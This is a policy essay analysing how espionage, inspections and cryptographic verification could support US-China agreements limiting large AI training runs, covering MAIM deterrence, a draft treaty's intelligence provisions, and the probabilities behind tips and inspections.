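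Bin Oslan and Johnson offer examples but no statistical test. One is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies. A jury in the United States convicted him in 2021, but the country kept trading with China. Bin Oslan and Johnson suggest that Xu went after secrets too valuable to ignore and left too many clues.

The model assumes that more damaging spying is easier to detect, which fits AI laboratories poorly. A spy could copy an AI model that cost billions of dollars to develop in a single quiet intrusion. A source who reports only the dates of training runs might do far less harm and still get caught, perhaps because she has to keep meeting her handler. A limit based on the chance of detection could therefore permit the theft but not the monitoring. The model also leaves out deception, such as planting evidence to provoke a quarrel.

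### Spying as the basis of deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave espionage a larger role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance by building an AI system. If spies found such a project, the threatened state could sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

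MAIM needs no treaty, but it needs good intelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may see a decisive advance that isn't there or miss a real one, particularly if it comes from better algorithms rather than more chips. Other critics doubt that rivals could agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, or that sabotage would stop a project spread across many sites. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, and that rival intelligence services can learn enough about the leading projects.

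How much is enough depends partly on how rare such bids are. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that China is making one, and that American intelligence would detect it 60 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real would be 39 per cent, so if Washington attacked after every alarm, about six attacks in ten would hit a country that wasn't making a bid.

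The problem with grim trigger also applies here, because if Washington were sure that its threat deterred China, it would treat any alarm as an error and not attack. However, MAIM depends less on shared evidence than the earlier punishments did. A state that punished by cheating needed to know whether its rival was about to stop cooperating, but sabotage benefits the attacker directly by stopping a dangerous project, even if the target doesn't know what the attacker saw. Washington might therefore act on a 39 per cent chance if it thought that a loss in the race would be permanent.

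If China had no such project, however, it would see an unprovoked attack and conclude that Washington was crippling its AI industry under a false pretext, and it might retaliate. Under the reference agreement, the two sides would usually lose only a round or two of cooperation after a mistaken response.

### What stronger security would hide

Companies and the American government have good reasons to keep spies out. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have warned their staff this year about risks such as strangers at conferences and drinking alone in hotel bars. In June a presidential memorandum told agencies to help AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

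Each of these measures would also make it harder for Beijing to check American compliance. Suppose Chinese intelligence detects half of all secret American runs and better security reduces this to 30 per cent. The deal in the first row of the earlier table needs a detection rate of 37 per cent, so it would fail even if neither government had intended to cheat. The belief-free plan would also fail if false alarms occurred in 2 per cent of honest rounds, because cheating would then raise the chance of a bad report by 28 percentage points, and the plan needs 29.

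Weak security is a poor way to make an agreement easier to monitor, because Washington could not leave a gap that only honest monitors would use. A laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to Russian intelligence or a criminal gang, neither of which is a party to the agreement.

Theft and monitoring often require different information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte or two, while the size and starting date of a training run fit in a text message. A laboratory could therefore limit how much data leaves its network and how many people can access the weights, without doing as much to hide its training runs. These limits would protect methods less well, since an engineer can explain a valuable idea in a few sentences. Vetting staff and isolating whole projects would stop both kinds of spying, so a government that chose these measures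 would have more need to offer the other side checks that reveal less.

Talks between the American and Chinese governments also produce intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Chinese delegates can learn about American programmes in the same way, and neither side has to break into anything. Chu also said that talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read that would have reason to say less at the next meeting.

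## Proposed AI agreements and how they would share intelligence

Several published designs would replace part of this spying with checks whose results both governments could see. The most complete is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt AI progress, while the reference agreement only gives warning of it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored building.

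*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Baker and colleagues, and separately Scher and Thiergart, compare methods of verification but do not draft a treaty.

| Design | Both governments see | Each keeps secret | Usable now | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Declarations, monitoring data, inspection results | Intelligence it chooses not to submit | Inspectors, whistleblower rules | Training code and data, to treaty staff |
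| Harack and colleagues' shared data centre | Test results | Models, data and the content of tests | Only some of the chips it needs | Whatever a security flaw lets out |
| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Results of agreed tests | Intelligence and whistleblowers' reports | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Data taken by tampered monitoring devices |
| Scher and Thiergart's inspections | Chip counts, camera footage | Code and data | Most of it | What inspectors notice inside |

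### Article X of the draft treaty

Article X makes national intelligence one of the treaty's main sources of evidence. Scher and colleagues saw no need for an international body to have its own spies, because governments that fear a rival's AI will watch it anyway. Governments would pass their findings to an Information Consolidation division inside the treaty's technical body.

The article copies the ABM Treaty's protection for national technical means (NTM), with two changes. It leaves out the exemption for current practices, so a state could no longer justify a roof that blocks observation by saying it had always built that way. It also counts cyber operations as NTM. A Chinese security team that found American monitoring software on a laboratory's servers might have to leave it there, provided the software was checking compliance and its use was consistent with international law. The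 team couldn't be sure from the code that the software was checking compliance, and the two governments would probably argue about whether international law allowed its use.

Whistleblowers would get protection that the older treaties never gave to human sources. The draft covers anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the treaty body or to "a Party". If an engineer in Beijing told American officials about a hidden cluster, China would break the treaty by punishing her, and other members would have to offer her asylum. The draft would not protect her if she sold those officials the laboratory's training methods.

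Two of the article's requirements conflict. The Information Consolidation division has to protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, but the technical body it belongs to must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Taken literally, an American intercept about a Chinese laboratory would reach Beijing as soon as Washington submitted it. Knowing this, Washington would submit very little. Scher and colleagues mention an intelligence-sharing rule under which whoever supplies a secret decides who else may see it, but Article X doesn't include that rule.

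Any party may request a challenge inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, a phrase the draft doesn't define. The treaty's Executive Council can ask for more information before it decides, so a government might have to reveal more about its source to win approval. The Council decides by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. China could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty. The consensus rule works better for inspections of third countries, which the United States and China could order jointly.

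Once the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who report only what is relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

Twenty-four hours is a long time when the threshold is as low as the draft's. Huawei's site at Horinger would need about 24 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so it could finish one of 10²⁴ in about six hours. The treaty would have to rely on continuous monitoring to catch forbidden runs at known sites, and challenge inspections would be more useful for finding hidden sites.

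Under Article XII, a party that failed to get an inspection could still sabotage or even bomb another's project to build superintelligence, provided it had credible evidence and acted as a last resort. It wouldn't need the Council's prior approval. It would have to publish what it targeted and why, but not the evidence. Washington would thus need Beijing's consent to inspect a Chinese site but not to attack it, which gives Beijing a strong reason to let inspectors in. If Beijing refused anyway and the United States attacked, other countries might have to judge the attack without seeing the intelligence behind it.

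### Shared results from secret data

Harack and colleagues come closest to solving the problem of private evidence. In their scheme, a laboratory's computers regularly produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that are each computed from a piece of data without revealing it. If the laboratory later altered the data, the string would no longer match.

When a check is due, the laboratory sends the real data to a data centre in a neutral country, which both governments have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings and then run the other government's tests. Both sides learn the result, but the testing government never sees the data, and the laboratory doesn't see everything in the tests. If an automatic test can't settle the question, a human assessor could study the data and send out a single yes or no, perhaps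 by raising a flag that people outside can see. Because the assessor would remember the data, Harack and colleagues consider restricting the assessor's later employment and, in extreme cases, having the assessor live for years in a place cut off from outside networks.

Recent Nvidia chips can already run agreed programs on data that neither party can read, which is enough for one version of the scheme. A second version needs new networking hardware. Harack and colleagues say the centre would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

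The neutral centre can test only the data it is given. It could help expose an undeclared run at a known site, because the declared jobs wouldn't account for all the computing. But it would receive no data from a hidden cluster, so Harack and colleagues still want national intelligence to check that each side's declarations are complete.

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers also monitor the computers, using security features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. These need much more research, and precise monitoring might require a separate device for every chip, or millions in total. Governments could use the other three layers much sooner: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, so even a secret project might have many potential witnesses, though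 automation could reduce that number.

These human sources differ in what both sides can see. A whistleblower's confidential report is as private as an intercept. Under the draft treaty, a researcher's own government could sit in on her interview. Both sides would then hear her answers, but she would probably say less.

Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now. They could also check, without reading any code, that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections within each group but only slow connections to the outside. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Under the reference agreement, a company could wire some of its buildings this way to show that they weren't being used for undeclared training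 runs.

### How fear of spying feeds on itself

More access also exposes more secrets, and Daley argues that this can start a feedback loop. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. The other side then has doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in that country use them to demand stricter checks. These require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

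AI could speed up the loop by extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A government can store the records and analyse them again with better software years later, so the inspected state has to consider what they might eventually reveal.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could point to a real technical problem, which is that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. They emphasised the assumptions that made this trick look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley concludes that science narrowed the range of reasonable answers but politicians decided how much doubt to accept. He expects the same argument over computing thresholds, where critics can always imagine a run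 split among enough sites to escape detection.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on a method, the two sides would test how much information it leaks when monitors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. No filter can control what an intelligence service infers from its other sources.

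He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about evasion. It would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep the methods secret, to avoid teaching people how to cheat. This might stop opponents from reviving the same technical objection whenever an agreement is close.

Daley doesn't estimate how strong the loop is, and the nuclear record suggests that governments can break it. Moscow and Washington failed to agree on inspections in 1963 but accepted regular inspections in later treaties. But those inspectors mostly looked at missiles, which revealed much less about the civilian economy than inspecting a data centre would.

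### From a secret tip to a shared answer

With two additions to the reference agreement, a government could use a secret tip to obtain evidence that both countries can see, without revealing the tip. First, each country would declare its large data centres, and each declared site would send both governments a daily commitment to its job records but keep the records themselves. Second, each government could demand up to 20 inspections a year in the other country without giving a reason or needing a vote.

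Suppose an engineer tells an American officer that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has been carrying out an undeclared training run for a week. The US government names the site and a range of dates but doesn't mention the engineer. Within 24 hours, inspectors from third countries, approved in advance by both governments, arrive at the site. They check that the job records match the daily strings and that the declared jobs account for the chips' working time. They report only whether the site carried out an undeclared run above the threshold, and they read the answer to both delegations at the same table so that it becomes common knowledge while the tip stays secret.

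In the running game, if China cheats in one round out of 20, a bad report raises the chance of a violation from 5 to 32 per cent. Suppose inspectors then miss one violation in ten and wrongly find one in 2 per cent of honest cases. If they find cheating, the chance rises to 96 per cent. If they don't, it falls back to about 5 per cent, roughly where it was before the report.

Unlike the delegates' announcements, this arrangement doesn't require Washington to be indifferent to the penalty, because the penalty depends on what the inspectors find, and Washington could rarely bring one about by inventing a tip. Washington also doesn't have to believe the tip, as it would before punishing under grim trigger. If unused inspections expire at the end of the year, there is almost no downside to sending inspectors, so even a slight suspicion is reason enough to send them to the site in the tip.

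A shared finding can also support a heavier penalty. In the earlier example of laboratory security, Chinese intelligence detected only 30 per cent of secret American runs and raised false alarms in 2 per cent of honest rounds, and the belief-free plan failed. If inspectors confirmed nine out of ten true tips, they would catch 27 per cent of secret runs. A penalty of about 1.5, slightly more than the 1.36 lost in a round of punishment under the belief-free plan, would then deter cheating. An honest state would almost never face the heavier penalty, since a false tip and a false finding would coincide only about four times in 10,000 rounds. Inspectors would still miss any run that produced no tip, unless they found it by chance.

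This version depends on technology that isn't ready. Without secure commitments, inspectors would have to read job logs and interview staff, which would expose more of the laboratory's work and make records easier to forge.

### False tips and fishing

Most tips could be wrong, and some might be planted. Beijing could feed false reports to an American source it had identified, so that Washington wasted its inspections. But Washington would also learn something about the source from each inspection that found no violation, much as players in the laboratory experiments learned from seeing the full record after each game.

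Washington might also use its inspections to gather secrets, for example by repeatedly choosing China's most advanced laboratory. With 20 freely chosen yes-or-no questions, it could in principle identify one number out of a million, such as the exact number of chips at a site. Daley wants negotiators to test for this kind of leak from repeated questions. Washington would learn much less if the inspectors could answer only one question, fixed in advance, about undeclared runs, although the inspectors would still remember what they saw.

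The choice of site can also expose the source. If Washington chooses most sites at random, an inspection that finds nothing gives Beijing little reason to suspect a leak, but one that finds a violation gives it much more. With 20 random inspections a year among 100 sites, the chance of visiting a particular site during a 24-day run is only about 1.3 per cent. If inspectors caught the run, Beijing would probably conclude that someone had told Washington about it.

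Remote checks could better hide the use of secret intelligence. If the neutral centre could test the records of 20 randomly chosen sites every month, the chance of catching the same run by luck would rise to about 16 per cent. Washington could then add the suspect site to a monthly batch, and Beijing would be less sure that there was a spy in its ranks.

### Refusal and delay

China could refuse to open the site. Both governments would know about the request and the refusal, so Beijing would expect a response. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The penalty for refusing would have to be at least as heavy as the penalty for an undeclared run, or a guilty state would always refuse.

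An honest state might also refuse an inspection, for example to protect an intelligence agency's computers. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. The reference agreement could do the same, provided each state listed its sensitive sites in advance. Otherwise, a state could call any suspect building sensitive on the day the inspectors arrived.

Delay is harder to deal with. Under the draft treaty's separate procedure for disputes, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, but the Executive Council has no deadline for approving an inspection. If no vote were required, inspectors could reach the site within a day. An operator could use that day to stop the run and delete its records, but the daily strings would show that records were missing. The agreement could count missing records as a violation.

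If a run looked especially dangerous, the two sides could use what Baker and colleagues call a precautionary pause, in which the suspect computers are switched off while the investigation continues. A pause would deprive an honest company of valuable computing time, so each government might have only one or two a year.

Because the records are sealed, Washington could also wait to include the site in the next monthly batch and still prove the violation weeks later, which would help protect the engineer. But a run that takes 24 days might be over by then, so Washington would have to decide whether stopping it was worth the risk to the engineer.
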